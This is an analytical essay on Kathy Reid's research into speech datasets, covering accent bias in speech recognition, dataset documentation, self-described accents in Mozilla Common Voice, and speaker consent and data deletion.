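# Kathy Reid on data governance, consent and representation in voice AI

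## Kathy Reid's work and her view of voice technology as a system

Kathy Reid is an Australian technologist and researcher who studies speech data, meaning the recordings, transcripts and speaker descriptions that developers use to build voice assistants, dictation software and automatic captions. She heads applied AI and machine learning at the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where data owners share datasets on terms they set. In 2026 she finished a doctorate on bias in speech data at the Australian National University (ANU). Her central claim is that voice technology fails some speakers because of how people collect, label, document and control recordings. She sees inaccurate models as part of the problem, but one that arises late in the process.

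Reid came to the subject through her own trouble with a voice assistant. Before her doctorate, she was Director of Developer Relations at Mycroft AI, an open-source voice assistant company, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Kathy Reid* profile. In the School's 2025 interview, *PhD Spotlight*, she recalled that the assistant often would not wake when she spoke to it, which she attributed to training recordings from men with deeper voices and a specific accent. Mycroft's users had similar trouble. In a thread on the company's forum, *Will not recognize kid voices*, one contributor wrote that more of the training data seemed to come from men and that the software had a little more difficulty with higher-pitched voices. This fits Reid's explanation, though the contributor was describing an impression and did not count the recordings.

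Reid's later jobs involved supplying speech data. She joined Mozilla in May 2020 and wrote a guide to training models with DeepSpeech, its speech recognition engine at the time. From 2021 to 2022 she contracted for the chipmaker NVIDIA, where she specified what recordings its speech projects needed. She also worked on Common Voice, a project Mozilla began in 2017 to build open datasets from speech recordings donated by volunteers. In a lecture at State Library Victoria (*Recording and transcript*), Reid (2026) said that its first English release contained 500 hours of speech from 20,000 speakers and that it covered 350 languages in March 2026. Volunteers at first only read sentences aloud, but they now also record unscripted answers to questions.

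The Data Collective grew out of Common Voice and now hosts all of its data. In *Your datasets, under your control*, a talk at a programmers' conference, Reid (2025) said that people who upload a dataset keep ownership of it, decide who may use it and for what, and can track who does. By March 2026 the platform had 16,000 users and 53,000 downloads. Much of the detail in Reid's arguments comes from her experience at Mozilla, but she also has a stake in the platform she recommends as a remedy, because her employer runs it. Her ties to Mozilla go back to her doctorate, when one of her advisers, Jofish Kaye, was the emerging technologies lead for Common Voice. In *Right the docs*, a paper on how practitioners use dataset documentation, Reid and Williams (2023) disclosed a research partnership between Reid and the Mozilla Foundation that carried no research funding.

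### From a recording to a caption

Automatic speech recognition is software that turns recorded speech into text. It is built using speech datasets, which are collections of recordings, usually with transcripts. People collect the recordings by asking speakers to read sentences, by recording conversation, or by reusing existing audio. LibriSpeech, one of the most used datasets, reuses free audiobooks from a project called LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. These recordings already came with accurate text.

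Most speech does not come with text, so people have to type it out. One practitioner told Reid and her ANU colleague Elizabeth Williams about a team that transcribed 12,000 recordings by hand to get 20 hours of speech. Another said that transcribers follow different conventions, especially for "um" and "uh", so what counts as a correct transcript can differ between datasets. The collectors may also record who is speaking. Common Voice, for example, lets volunteers choose whether to give their age, gender and accent. These speaker labels have little role in training the software to transcribe, but they are very important later.

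During training, the software repeatedly predicts the text for each recording, compares its prediction with the transcript, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. Older systems used an acoustic model to turn audio into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and a language model to assemble those into likely words. Reid explains in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Are you listening to me?* that developers moved around 2016 to "end-to-end" systems, which turn audio into written characters without the phoneme step, though often with a language model still choosing among possible words. OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of audio, compared with the 500 hours in the first Common Voice release.

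Developers then test the software on recordings for which they have reference transcripts. The usual score is word error rate: the number of wrongly substituted, omitted and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. A famous mistake from Canberra serves as an example. On 13 August 2021 Andrew Barr, who heads the government of the Australian Capital Territory, said at a press conference: "I want to thank all Canberrans for doing the right thing." The automated captions, as Larkins (2021), in *Proud Ken Behrens*, reported at the time, had Barr thanking "Ken Behrens". Barr spoke eleven words. "Ken" replaced "all" and "Behrens" replaced "Canberrans", with nothing dropped or added:

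(2 substitutions + 0 omissions + 0 additions) ÷ 11 words = 0.18, or 18 percent.

Reid's own retelling shortens the remark to "Good job, Canberrans". In that version, the same error counts as one substitution and one addition over three words, for a score of 67 percent. The score depends heavily on how much correct speech surrounds a mistake. It also weights every word equally, so losing "Canberrans" raises the score no more than losing "the".

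An overall error rate can be low even when the software works badly for some speakers. Suppose a test has 900 words from speakers with one accent and 100 from speakers with another, and the software gets 45 of the first and 40 of the second wrong. The overall error rate is 8.5 percent, but the separate rates are 5 percent and 40 percent, and nobody can calculate those unless someone noted each speaker's accent. Reid said in her lecture that DeepSpeech got eight or nine words in ten right and that error rates have since fallen below 3 percent. That is a large improvement, but any such figure applies only to the recordings used in the test.

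Finally, someone uses the software, and the setting affects how much damage an error does. A person has time to check the text when a service transcribes interviews in bulk, but almost none during live captioning.

### What cybernetics adds

Cybernetics is the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, in which a process's results affect the process itself. At ANU, Reid learned to apply it to sociotechnical systems, meaning technology together with the people, institutions, rules and history that shape it. In the *PhD Spotlight* interview, she contrasted this with the linear reasoning she associates with computer science, in which A causes B and B causes C. Someone reasoning linearly about a voice assistant that does not respond to women would conclude that too few recordings of women led to a poor model, and would add more of them. Reid would also ask why the recordings included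 so few women, and what will keep the next dataset from having the same problem.

Reid's explanation is partly historical. Systems of the 1960s matched phonemes to words by fixed rules, so a given sequence of sounds almost always produced the same word. Statistical systems worked with probabilities, which let them handle far larger vocabularies but meant that any guess could be wrong. She also describes a feedback effect, which she and Williams call a reinforcing loop. One developer told them that his team had copied the structure of a well-known speech dataset without much thought, because it was well known. If the original dataset has no field for accent, the copy will lack one too, and the next team will have two such datasets to follow.

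Reid also asks who makes the choices that shape data. She likes to say that data is "never raw, it's always cooked", a line she adapts from the scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Lisa Gitelman. In a 2026 podcast from State Library Victoria, she described a job at a large company, which she declined to name, where a colleague handed her a list of languages to find data for. She asked which Spanish they wanted and got a blank look. Whoever wrote the list had already partly decided who the product would understand, probably without noticing.

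In a conference talk, Reid (2021) argued that commercial voice companies focus on the most profitable markets, which are mostly white and Western. Open-source assistants struggle to compete partly because content owners such as Spotify control which channels can carry their material. Collecting more recordings would not change either of these conditions. Reid proposed wider adoption of open assistants, investment in languages with little data, and more care from the public about whom they give their voices to.

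Finally, Reid says cybernetics taught her that the future is never a given, and that people who want a particular world have to act to bring it about. This duty is a moral commitment that no experiment on speech software could confirm or refute, but it explains why so much of her work ends in proposals.

### Ken Behrens, twice over

Reid's best-known illustration is the Canberra caption, which she analysed in the essay *Ken Behrens* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2022). The Canberra Times tracked down a real Ken Behrens, a nature photographer and tour guide in Africa, who was somewhat baffled by the episode.

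Taken as a model error, the caption would have two causes. Australians tend to say something like "CAN-bra" and Americans something closer to "can-BEH-ra", so an acoustic model that had learned mostly from American speakers might turn Barr's syllables into the letters "k-e-n" and "b-e-r-e-n-s". The language model then picks likely words. "Canberra" is common in written text because it is a capital city, but "Canberran" is rare and may have been missing from the vocabulary altogether, so the model would choose a name that sounded similar. On this reading the fix is simple. Reid recommends adding local words, such as the names for a city's inhabitants, before using the software in that city.

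Her longer version starts much earlier, with the expense of speech data, which leads many companies to build on free datasets. Those datasets often lack data provenance, the traceable history of who made the data, who agreed to its use and how it was changed. Accents may be unlabelled, so a developer cannot tell whether Australian voices are missing and cannot rebalance the mix. The resulting model goes into live captioning, where a person has seconds to catch a mistake. At each step, someone makes an ordinary decision under ordinary constraints. Reid also proposes documenting the training data and testing the finished model by accent and subject matter.

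In 2022 Reid called her account "informed speculation" and hedged it with "could" and "might". By the 2025 interview, and again in the 2026 lecture, she stated as fact that the training data mentioned Ken Behrens more often than Canberrans. The essay does not establish that. Its Google Books chart shows that "Canberran" is much rarer than "Canberra", which is a different comparison. Reid contacted the captioning company, AI-Media, and thanked it for its feedback, but she did not report what data its software had learned from. "Ken" is a common first name and "Behrens" a fairly common German surname, so a system could also have put the two together without the photographer appearing in its training data.

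The human role in the error is also uncertain. Reid describes a transcriptionist who failed to catch it in time, while Larkins wrote of automated captions on a social media video. Reid's explanation is plausible but is still an inference. Parts of it would be easy to check by running the sentence through the same software in an American and an Australian accent, with and without "Canberrans" in the vocabulary.

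### Documentation as a leverage point

On 30 January 2026, Reid (2026) announced on the social network Mastodon that she had defended her thesis on dataset documentation "as a leverage point for better speech technologies", with minor corrections to come. The Australian National University research portal lists her conference papers, policy papers and public submissions but no thesis, so her 2023 paper with Williams is the best published guide to what she means by that phrase.

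The systems analyst Donella Meadows gave the standard account of the phrase "leverage points" in *Leverage Points*. She used it for places in a complex system, such as a company or a city, where a small change to one part can alter the whole. She ranked twelve of them. Adjusting numbers, such as a tax rate, ranked last. Changing who has access to what information ranked in the middle, below changing the rules, the goals and the outlook behind the whole system. To illustrate the effect of information, she told a story about identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and some with it in the front hall. Households that could see the meter used about 30 percent less electricity.

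Dataset documentation is a written record of what a dataset contains, where it came from, how it was made and how it may be used. Like the meter in the hall, it works by giving people information. It doesn't change the recordings, and Reid and Williams say it is "not sufficient" for tackling bias. It helps when developers respond by rebalancing the training data, gathering more varied speech, or training the model further on voices it handles badly. Better documentation takes little effort at the start and could in principle affect every model built on the dataset. Reid and Williams reviewed nine datasets and found many gaps in their documentation. They suggest that journals and data-sharing platforms should demand complete documentation, which is in line with Meadows's ranking of rules above information.

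### The case for a narrower target

An engineer could accept most of this history and still prefer to work on the error rate, because anyone with the same recordings can reproduce it. The engineer can also change one thing and rerun the test to see whether the change helped. For example, in another forum thread, *Girlfriend can't wake Mycroft*, a user whose female relatives could not reliably activate the assistant reported an improvement after switching to a newer wake-word model, which did not require reforming the economics of voice technology.

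Whisper is a larger example of the same point. OpenAI has disclosed little about where Whisper's training audio came from, which is nearly the opposite of what Reid recommends, yet her tests found that it handles Australian English well. Accuracy can therefore improve a lot without good documentation. But the same tests found that Whisper did badly on several other accents, and Reid could run them only because she had already sorted the accent descriptions in Common Voice's English recordings. OpenAI had evaluated Whisper by language, not by accent. An accuracy target reveals failures only for groups that somebody has labelled. This is the strongest argument for Reid's wider view, because it means the engineer's own method depends on documentation.

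Reid's view of voice technology as a system gets weaker as she broadens it, because it becomes harder to test. She closes the *Ken Behrens* essay by urging readers to ask how a system's components interacted to yield an outcome, a question that can be answered whatever the outcome was. In the 2025 interview, she described foreign AI companies bringing their products to Australia as "techno colonisation". That may be a fair political judgment, but measuring captions could not settle it.

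The claim about leverage is easier to test, which is a strength. Reid and Williams interviewed 13 practitioners and called their study exploratory. They did not measure whether better documentation leads to fairer software. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same recordings and budget, supplying full documentation to only half of them, and comparing the resulting gaps in word error rate between accents. If the gaps were similar in both groups, documentation might still be worth having for other reasons, such as consent, but it would be hard to keep calling it a leverage point for accuracy.

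## Whose speech is recorded and who names their accent

Reid treats collecting voices and labelling accents as matters of representation. In her view, a speech dataset represents a group when it includes the group's voices and members have had a say in how it describes them. A dataset can meet one condition without the other, for example by containing thousands of Scottish voices labelled "British" or by offering a detailed accent menu that few speakers fill in.

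### Why Reid says "underserved"

Engineers call a language "low-resource" when there is little data to train on. In her 2026 lecture, Reid said she avoids this term and "under-resourced" because both treat language data as a form of capital. She prefers "underserved", since she thinks technology should serve languages and not the other way round. She admitted that the choice is political. It is also fairly recent, as the abstract for her 2020 talk at PyConAU, a programmers' conference, referred to "under-resourced languages".

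Reid's main example is Kiswahili, the common language of much of East Africa. She put its speakers at 100 to 150 million, and Mozilla Foundation's *The Politics of Language* puts them at more than 200 million. Icelandic has about 330,000 speakers, but it had better speech recognition than Kiswahili in 2021, when Common Voice received $3.5 million to work on Kiswahili. Reid attributes the difference to money, saying that Iceland's GDP is much higher than Kenya's or Tanzania's. Iceland's GDP is higher per person but smaller in total than either country's. Money could still explain the difference, either because Icelandic customers can spend more or because language technology receives public funding. The comparison shows that having many speakers is not enough to attract developers.

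"Underserved" also covers a problem that "low-resource" misses. English has more data than any other language, but software can still serve a Malaysian speaker of English badly. But an engineer can't tell from "underserved" whether the missing piece is recordings, transcripts or a company willing to use them.

### Who donates recordings

In the State Library Victoria podcast, Reid said that younger people and men supply most of the recordings in most Common Voice languages. Speaking from memory, she named Japanese and some southern African languages as exceptions. She also said that older women in particular need better representation. The datasheets for the March 2026 release allow a partial check of these claims. The table compares the English, Catalan and Kiswahili editions of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Its percentages cover only clips whose speakers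 stated their gender or age.

| | English | Catalan | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours recorded | 3,766 | 3,891 | 1,064 |
| Speakers | 99,724 | 36,911 | 1,518 |
| Clips from men | 71% | 71% | 48% |
| Clips from people under 30 | 48% | 7% | 73% |
| Clips from people aged 50 or over | 16% | 71% | 7% |

The English data fit Reid's description, but the true gender balance could differ because 78 percent of the English speakers recorded at least some clips without stating a gender. Those clips make up 39 percent of the total.

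Catalan is Reid's favourite exception. It has more recorded hours than English, and she said that its speakers are much older and much better balanced by gender. The datasheet clearly supports her on age, but it supports her on gender only if one counts speakers rather than clips. The Catalan volunteers include 3,816 men and 3,346 women, but the men recorded two and a half times as many clips as the women. A developer who trained on all of the clips would get a gender mix as lopsided as in English.

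Reid attributes the Catalan numbers to history. Spain suppressed the language for many years, the independence movement made people eager to record it, and younger people, she said, never learned to speak it. The last claim is doubtful, because schools in Catalonia have taught largely in Catalan since the 1980s. Older people who lived through the suppression may simply be more motivated to donate recordings.

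Kiswahili has 1,064 hours of recordings, but they contain less variety than you would expect from that total because volunteers have recorded each sentence about five times on average, compared with one and a half times in English. In *On the Tolerance of Repetition Before Performance Degradation*, Siminyu, Reid and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this repetition there can be before a Kiswahili speech recogniser becomes less accurate. Volunteers had also confirmed only 392 of the 1,064 hours as matching their sentences.

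### Whose version of the language

Someone also has to decide what counts as the language. Mozilla's project to collect Kiswahili speech faced this question early, because people still dispute the origins of the standard form and the colonial influence on it. In late 2021, Mozilla Foundation asked a team of Kiswahili linguists to advise it. Common Voice now lists six variants, from Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as the standard, but only about 7 percent of the clips have a variant label.

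Uyghur, a language of north-western China, raised the same problem in its writing. Some Uyghur speakers prefer to write in Perso-Arabic script and others in Cyrillic. Common Voice changed its platform to accept transcripts of the same speech in either script. Reid described this as a choice to support the broadest possible group of speakers. She declined to call it neutral, because she regards neutrality as a political position too.

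It is unclear how much Cyrillic material the change has added. Reid said in March 2026 that Common Voice records Uyghur in both scripts, but the Uyghur edition of *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* from the same month lists only an Arabic-script variant. Barely 1 percent of the clips have a variant label, so some Cyrillic text may be unlabelled. Some Uyghur speakers also use Latin letters. UKIJ, a Uyghur software group, offers its dictionary app in all three scripts, according to its *Uyghur Voice Recording Project Reaches 501 Hours on Mozilla Common Voice*.

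Many people also mix languages within a sentence, which no choice of script can accommodate. Reid's examples include Sheng, spoken in Nairobi, which combines Kiswahili and English. These speakers cannot answer accurately when a form asks for one language.

### Letting speakers describe their own accents

Until mid-2022, Common Voice volunteers who wanted to specify their accent had to pick it from a menu, which had 16 options for English. Mozilla then let them type their own descriptions. In *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams (2023) used these entries to study how people describe their accents in their own words.

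They first examined 12 open datasets, including Common Voice. Five had no accent information, and none used a recognised standard for naming language varieties. One such standard, BCP-47, uses the code "en-AU" for all speakers of Australian English, which hides differences between, say, a recent migrant and someone whose family has spoken English in Australia for generations.

For the main study, Reid and Williams took the English recordings in Common Voice version 11 and kept one row per speaker. After they removed people who had given no accent, they had 14,822 accent entries. Some came from the menu, some from free text and some from both. They then processed the entries as follows:

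- They split each entry at its commas, with extra rules for descriptions that themselves contained commas.
- They merged different wordings of the same thing. "Midwestern United States", for instance, appeared in about ten forms.
- They broke up phrases that combined several descriptions.
- They machine-translated entries in other languages.
- They recorded a link between any two descriptions that a speaker had used together.

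One volunteer wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". RP is Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England. The rules turned this phrase into three items. "Indian" is a geographic description. "Received Pronunciation" is a named accent and a marker of register, the kind of language people use in a particular social setting. "Tinge" describes strength. Every pair of items is linked, but the links have no direction, so the result doesn't show which accent was only a tinge. Someone who wrote "RP with a tinge of Indian" would probably sound quite different but would have produced the same items and links.

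The 14,822 entries contained 164 distinct "accents", a term used loosely enough to include "tinge". Speakers had supplied 148 of them, and the other 16 were the menu options. Reid and Williams sorted the accents into categories. Seven fitted more than one ("Kiwi" names both an accent and a country), which made 171 descriptors in total. About two-thirds were geographic: 44 regions within countries, 42 countries, 15 larger regions such as "European", 10 cities and one other. The rest described things like language background ("non-native speaker"), register ("educated"), strength ("mild") and voice quality ("sassy").

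These figures count labels, not people. Even "Midwestern United States", which the paper describes as frequent, came from 17 speakers. Most of the 14,822 people probably used only the menu, which is unsurprising because free text had been available for less than a year. The study is good evidence that people describe accents in ways the menu can't capture, but it isn't good evidence that many people want to do so.

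The same caution applies to a finding Reid likes to cite. Some speakers described their accent as "European" (six people), "Slavic" (six) or "Eastern European" (five), often without naming a country. The paper speculates that conflict in the region may make people reluctant to claim a national identity, but calls the evidence weak. In her 2026 lecture, Reid said more firmly that people "often" use regional descriptions and linked this to power and geopolitics, but seventeen answers are too few to support much of that.

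Reid and Williams acknowledged other limits. Common Voice contributors are self-selected and tend to have free time, technical skill and a suitable device. Other volunteers check whether each recording matches its sentence, but nobody checks the accent labels. The menu may also have influenced what people typed. Reid and Williams noted that testing this would require showing different versions of the form to different volunteers, which they had not done.

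They later published a revised version of the study. It uses version 13 and repeats the method on Kiswahili, according to Reid's post on Mozilla's forum, *Common Voice and accent choice*. Her 2026 lecture gave different numbers again, with 15,000 descriptions reduced to about 285 accents. She did not say which release that figure comes from, so it can't be used to correct or confirm the 164. She also dated the accent feature to 2024 in the lecture, but the paper's date of mid-2022 is more likely to be right, because she also gave 2022 in a 2026 conference tutorial, *Make Whisper speak Australian with Mozilla Data Collective speech datasets*.

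Self-description also has a practical drawback. Some Catalan volunteers found it hard to place their accent in the standard categories, and researchers who needed reliable labels had specialists listen to the recordings and identify the accents. This gives more consistent data, but takes the decision away from the speaker. Reid and Williams also made some decisions for speakers when they judged which wordings meant the same thing.

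Common Voice has only partly adopted the idea. The raw files keep the descriptions that people typed, and the subset of Australian speakers in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice v24 English* (2026) includes "Queenslandish" and "Educated Australian Accent". But the main English datasheet still lists the 16 menu options and puts everything else under "Other", without showing how the 1,651 speakers in that category described themselves. At least 42 percent of the English clips have no accent label.

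### Testing Whisper, and whether scale closes the gap

Reid used her sorted accent labels to test OpenAI's Whisper. In the 2025 interview with the ANU School of Cybernetics, she said it did poorly on Scottish English and many Asian accents of English. In 2026 she added that it handled New Zealand English even better than Australian, but that it "fails abysmally" with Malaysian, Singaporean and Thai accents. She suspects that Whisper's training data contained little speech from people with the accents it handles badly, but acknowledges that she can't be sure.

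Reid gave no error rates in either account, and did not say which size of Whisper she tested or how many speakers she had for each accent. The number of speakers could matter a lot, because a few unclear recordings could shift the results for a small group. Even the 2026 release has only 154 speakers who chose Malaysian English and 110 who chose Singaporean, and the menu has no Thai option.

Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, also found that Whisper recognised American and Canadian English better than British and Australian, and native accents better than non-native ones. DiChristofano and colleagues (2022), in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite a 2017 audit, predating Whisper, that found higher error rates for Scottish speakers than for Californians and New Zealanders.

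But Whisper came out in 2022, and many engineers would expect larger models and more data to fix its weaknesses. *How biased is Whisper?*, a 2025 evaluation on two collections of accented English, offers some support for this. It found that larger Whisper models performed better on diverse accents than smaller ones. If that trend continued, Reid's labels might matter less with each new release.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues provide the best test of this view in *Connecting the Dots*. They ran 16 speech recognisers, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used as benchmarks. For each set, they measured the difference in word error rate between a standard accent, usually mainstream American, and the accent with the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British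 English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented against American English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had started to widen again with the latest recognisers.

Progress was also uneven from one system to the next. Meta's 2023 recogniser MMS made far more errors than an earlier Whisper model on English spoken with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, with a difference of 65 percentage points on one set of sentences. Metzger and colleagues think this happens because of what developers check before a release. Of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' own reports, only 12 took any account of accent diversity. Developers may therefore never find out that a new system does worse on Nkore-accented English, though they would notice the same problem with American English straight away.

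The study tested only 16 systems, so it could easily have missed a moderate downward trend, and its non-significant result doesn't rule out improvement. The teams that built the recognisers had different aims, and some, including the MMS team, put covering many languages ahead of accuracy in English. In the one set of unscripted speech, the American comparison was a single recording by one of the researchers. The study also includes no recognisers from 2026, which may do better.

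Larger models can reduce errors for every group while increasing the relative disparity between them. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10 to 4 percent for one accent and from 30 to 20 percent for another. The gap falls from 20 to 16 percentage points, but the second group goes from three times as many errors as the first to five times as many, so whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. On the evidence up to 2025, larger models reduce errors but do not reliably make recognition of the worst-served accents as accurate as that of others.

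Reid's own remedy involves more data, as long as it has accent labels. Her January 2026 tutorial taught people to fine-tune Whisper (train it a little further) on recordings from about 700 speakers with Australian accents. She gave no error rates from before and after the fine-tuning. The recordings are of people reading prepared sentences aloud, and according to the datasheet they contain no Australian vocabulary. They might help Whisper with Australian vowels, but they won't help it with Australian words such as "servo" (petrol station).

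### Accent labels can also help sort people

The hardest objection to Reid's work on accents is that labels that expose bias can also do harm. For example, someone could use recordings labelled as Scottish to train an accent classifier that guesses where a speaker comes from. An accent can hint at class, education or migration history, so an organisation could use the classifier to treat callers differently without asking them anything.

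Reid and Williams called detailed accent data a "double-edged sword". They worried that police could use an accent classifier to pick out suspects, and said that identifying suspects had been the main motive for recent work on Turkish accents. Call centres already try to infer callers' emotions, and could try to infer their accents next. Reid and Williams also imagined a benign use, in which a service gives migrants priority in a queue. On utilitarian grounds, they judged that the benefit of being able to check systems for bias outweighed the possible misuse.

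Two years later, Reid sounded more worried, though she did not withdraw her earlier argument. She told the ANU School of Cybernetics about a paper in which, as she described it, a Turkish government department could tell where immigrants came from by their accents. She imagined Services Australia, which handles welfare payments, detecting a caller's accent and drawing conclusions about their education. She called this "automated accent bias", said people were not paying enough attention to it, and hoped to work on preventing it.

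That argument is reasonable. A police force or a large company can pay people to label its own recordings, but independent researchers usually depend on open data, so removing accent labels from Common Voice might stop more audits than abuses. The labels have also proved useful for auditing elsewhere. *commonvoice benchmark catalan accents* divides Catalan recordings into ten test sets, one for each combination of five accents and two genders, so developers can see which speakers their software fails.

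But Reid and Williams asserted that the benefits are greater without estimating how many people audits would help or how many a classifier could harm. Adding up benefits and harms also ignores who receives them. Common Voice volunteers choose to give their accents, but a person who phones a welfare office has not, and may never have heard of the dataset that made the classifier possible. Migrants could benefit from better captions but be harmed more if an agency used their accents against them.

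They also didn't consider whether auditors could manage with fewer labelled recordings. Testing a recogniser takes far fewer recordings than training one, so Mozilla could in principle publish detailed accent labels for a small test set and restrict access to the rest. This would make misuse harder, but it would also hinder the fine-tuning that Reid teaches, which needs hundreds of labelled speakers. The 2026 English datasheet forbids users to identify individual speakers or re-share the files. It doesn't forbid accent classification, so a developer could train a system to sort callers by accent without breaking either rule.

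## What speakers agreed to and what datasets disclose

Reid believes that people should agree to the way developers actually use their voices, and that anyone who later uses a dataset should be able to trace that agreement. She makes the point mostly through questions. In the State Library Victoria podcast, she asked where the data behind popular AI models came from, what changes it went through, who consented to give it and where its value went.

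Agreeing to be recorded, agreeing to have the recording published and agreeing to have software trained on it are three different things. A woman might tell a local library about her childhood on condition that the tape stays in the building. A man might post his own story on YouTube and still object when a company trains a model on it. Training also has different purposes, since a recording can help a speech recogniser learn to transcribe other people or a speech synthesiser learn to talk in the speaker's voice.

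### From audiobooks to synthetic voices

Volunteers for LibriVox agreed to record themselves reading old books and to let anyone listen. In 2015, Vassil Panayotov and three colleagues turned 982 hours of these recordings into LibriSpeech, which they built for speech recognition, as the title of their paper states. Reid said in her lecture that LibriSpeech was never intended for that purpose, but this is true of LibriVox, not LibriSpeech.

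LibriVox readers put their recordings in the public domain, which lets anyone use them for anything. Reid's standard for consent is stricter than the view that a reader who gives up all control has agreed to every later use. LibriVox began in 2005, and a volunteer who recorded Dickens that year was probably not thinking about voice assistants. Many readers might have said yes to machine learning, since they were already working for free on a public project, but the public-domain dedication meant that nobody had to ask them.

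The recordings have since spread widely. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 114 datasets that include human voices, found that half of the speech recognition papers it counted used LibriSpeech. LibriVox was also the most popular source for datasets that reuse an existing collection. One dataset drawn from LibriVox, LJSpeech, contains about 24 hours of speech from a single reader who volunteered to read books. Developers use it to build synthetic voices.

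### Chefs, diners, scavengers and hoarders

A developer who wants to know what speakers agreed to usually has to rely on dataset documentation, the subject of *Right the docs*. For the interviews, Reid and Williams approached 32 people who worked with voice data or something close to it. Nineteen declined and 13 took part, eight of them living in the United States or Australia. The interviewees described four roles, which the paper names after people's relationships with food:

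- Chefs build a dataset to a specification, such as a set percentage of each accent.
- Diners order data from companies that collect or label it.
- Scavengers look for free datasets because they can't afford to order. One open-source developer said that suppliers wanted tens of thousands of dollars.
- Hoarders store recordings, often a by-product of their business, in case they turn out to be useful.

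A chef can ask speakers directly for consent, but a scavenger has only what earlier collectors wrote down about it. A hoarder doesn't yet know what the recordings will be used for and so can't tell speakers.

Reid and Williams then drew on the interviews and earlier research to make a rubric of 41 elements. Its seven categories cover a dataset's identification, purpose, creation, basic characteristics, speakers and speech, related models and papers, and privacy and limitations. They applied it to the documentation of nine datasets, which they chose because they differed in purpose, licence and type of speech.

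Eight of the nine datasets included some information about speakers' gender, though in two cases only in an accompanying paper. Two covered accent, one covered age, and one covered nationality. None included a statement of its biases or limitations. Six were harder to trace because they lacked a persistent identifier, a reference that still leads to a dataset after its files are moved. One interviewee had used a popular dataset for a while before noticing, by listening, that all of its speakers were North American, although this information was in the dataset's academic paper.

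The rubric has no element for consent, which is surprising given how much Reid now emphasises it. The subject comes up only in an appendix that summarises how the creators collected each dataset. Four of its entries matter most here:

| Dataset | Source of the speech | Entry on speakers' consent |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | LibriVox audiobooks | None, only a note that this is a secondary use of a volunteer project |
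| VoxCeleb | YouTube videos | "Not provided" |
| TED-LIUM | Videos of TED talks | "Unknown" |
| LJSpeech | One LibriVox reader | "Not stated" |

"Not provided" could mean that the speakers didn't consent or that the documentation doesn't cover the question. A mistake in the LJSpeech entry also shows how easily people lose track of provenance. The entry describes LJSpeech as a subset of LibriSpeech, but the recordings came straight from LibriVox, and the reader made them in 2016 and 2017, after LibriSpeech came out.

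Hutiri and colleagues looked for consent more systematically, using nine questions such as whether the documentation mentioned that speakers had consented. They gave a dataset credit if it satisfied any one of them. About half of the audited datasets were scraped or derived from earlier collections, and even by this generous test, consent was largely absent from their documentation. The audit examined only documents, so some speakers may have consented without anyone recording it.

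Reid and Williams chose a small sample for its variety. Such a sample can reveal a problem and show how it affects someone's work, but "two in nine" is not an estimate of the proportion of speech datasets that describe accents. They planned to test their findings with a questionnaire for a larger group. Companies may also keep better records of their private datasets, though Reid and Williams thought this unlikely.

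In a 2021 study that Reid and Williams cite, Karen Boyd found that datasheets helped engineers notice ethical problems in training data. But an engineer who notices that an accent is missing still has to find recordings of it and the money to pay for them.

For datasets with gaps in their documentation, they suggest using software to guess each speaker's age, gender and accent. They acknowledge that the guesses would be less accurate and that people could misuse the software. It would also give an accent label to people who had never offered one, which fits poorly with Reid's view that speakers should describe their own accents.

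### Slow consent

Slow consent is the Mozilla Data Collective's term for making people who download a dataset stop and consider its conditions. Reid contrasts it with the usual habit of ticking a box without thinking. Only the downloader consents at this point. The speakers gave their consent, if at all, when they made the recordings. If a developer downloads recordings to improve captions and later uses them to build an accent classifier, nobody goes back to the speakers for permission.

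Slow consent could still protect speakers indirectly if developers who read the conditions are more likely to follow them, but Reid gave no figures on how many people read them. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) begin with a notice in capital letters about mandatory arbitration and a class action waiver, which looks a lot like the terms people already accept without reading.

Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, gives speakers more choice. The *Privacy Policy* for its voice donation project lists training its own speech models and releasing a public dataset as separate purposes, each based on the donor's consent. This comes closer to Reid's standard, although once the dataset is public, strangers decide how it is used.

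### Taking a recording back

Common Voice volunteers can ask Mozilla to delete their recordings, but those who also want to delete their accounts should ask about the recordings first, according to a June 2024 version of a Mozilla help page. Once an account is gone, Mozilla can't tell which recordings belonged to it, and they stay in the database without a name. People can also contribute without an account, which presumably makes their recordings harder to find. Mozilla warns that it may be unable to honour every request because of "data integrity issues".

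Copies that other people have already downloaded are harder to deal with. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)*, an entry based on information from the project, says that Common Voice keeps a list of downloaders to respond to deletion requests and tries to limit copies of the dataset on other sites. According to Mozilla Foundation's announcement on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, since October 2025 developers have needed a Data Collective account to download Common Voice, so the list should now be more complete.

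A list of downloaders lets Mozilla contact them, but not delete their copies. Mozilla Data Collective still offers the 2026 releases under CC0, which waives copyright and can't be revoked for copies already in circulation. Deleting a recording also doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model without the recording or find a reliable way to remove its influence.

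A volunteer's legal position is also uncertain. Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that rights to delete data or withdraw consent depend on where a person lives, and that some requests may go unfulfilled. It describes the Common Voice clips as "not reasonably linkable by a listener to any individual or device". That seems overstated, because a friend could recognise a voice, and speaker recognition software could match a clip to another recording of the same person. Mozilla Data Collective's more cautious *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) require written approval for data that someone could reasonably use to create biometric identifiers, which on a strict reading covers almost any recording of speech.

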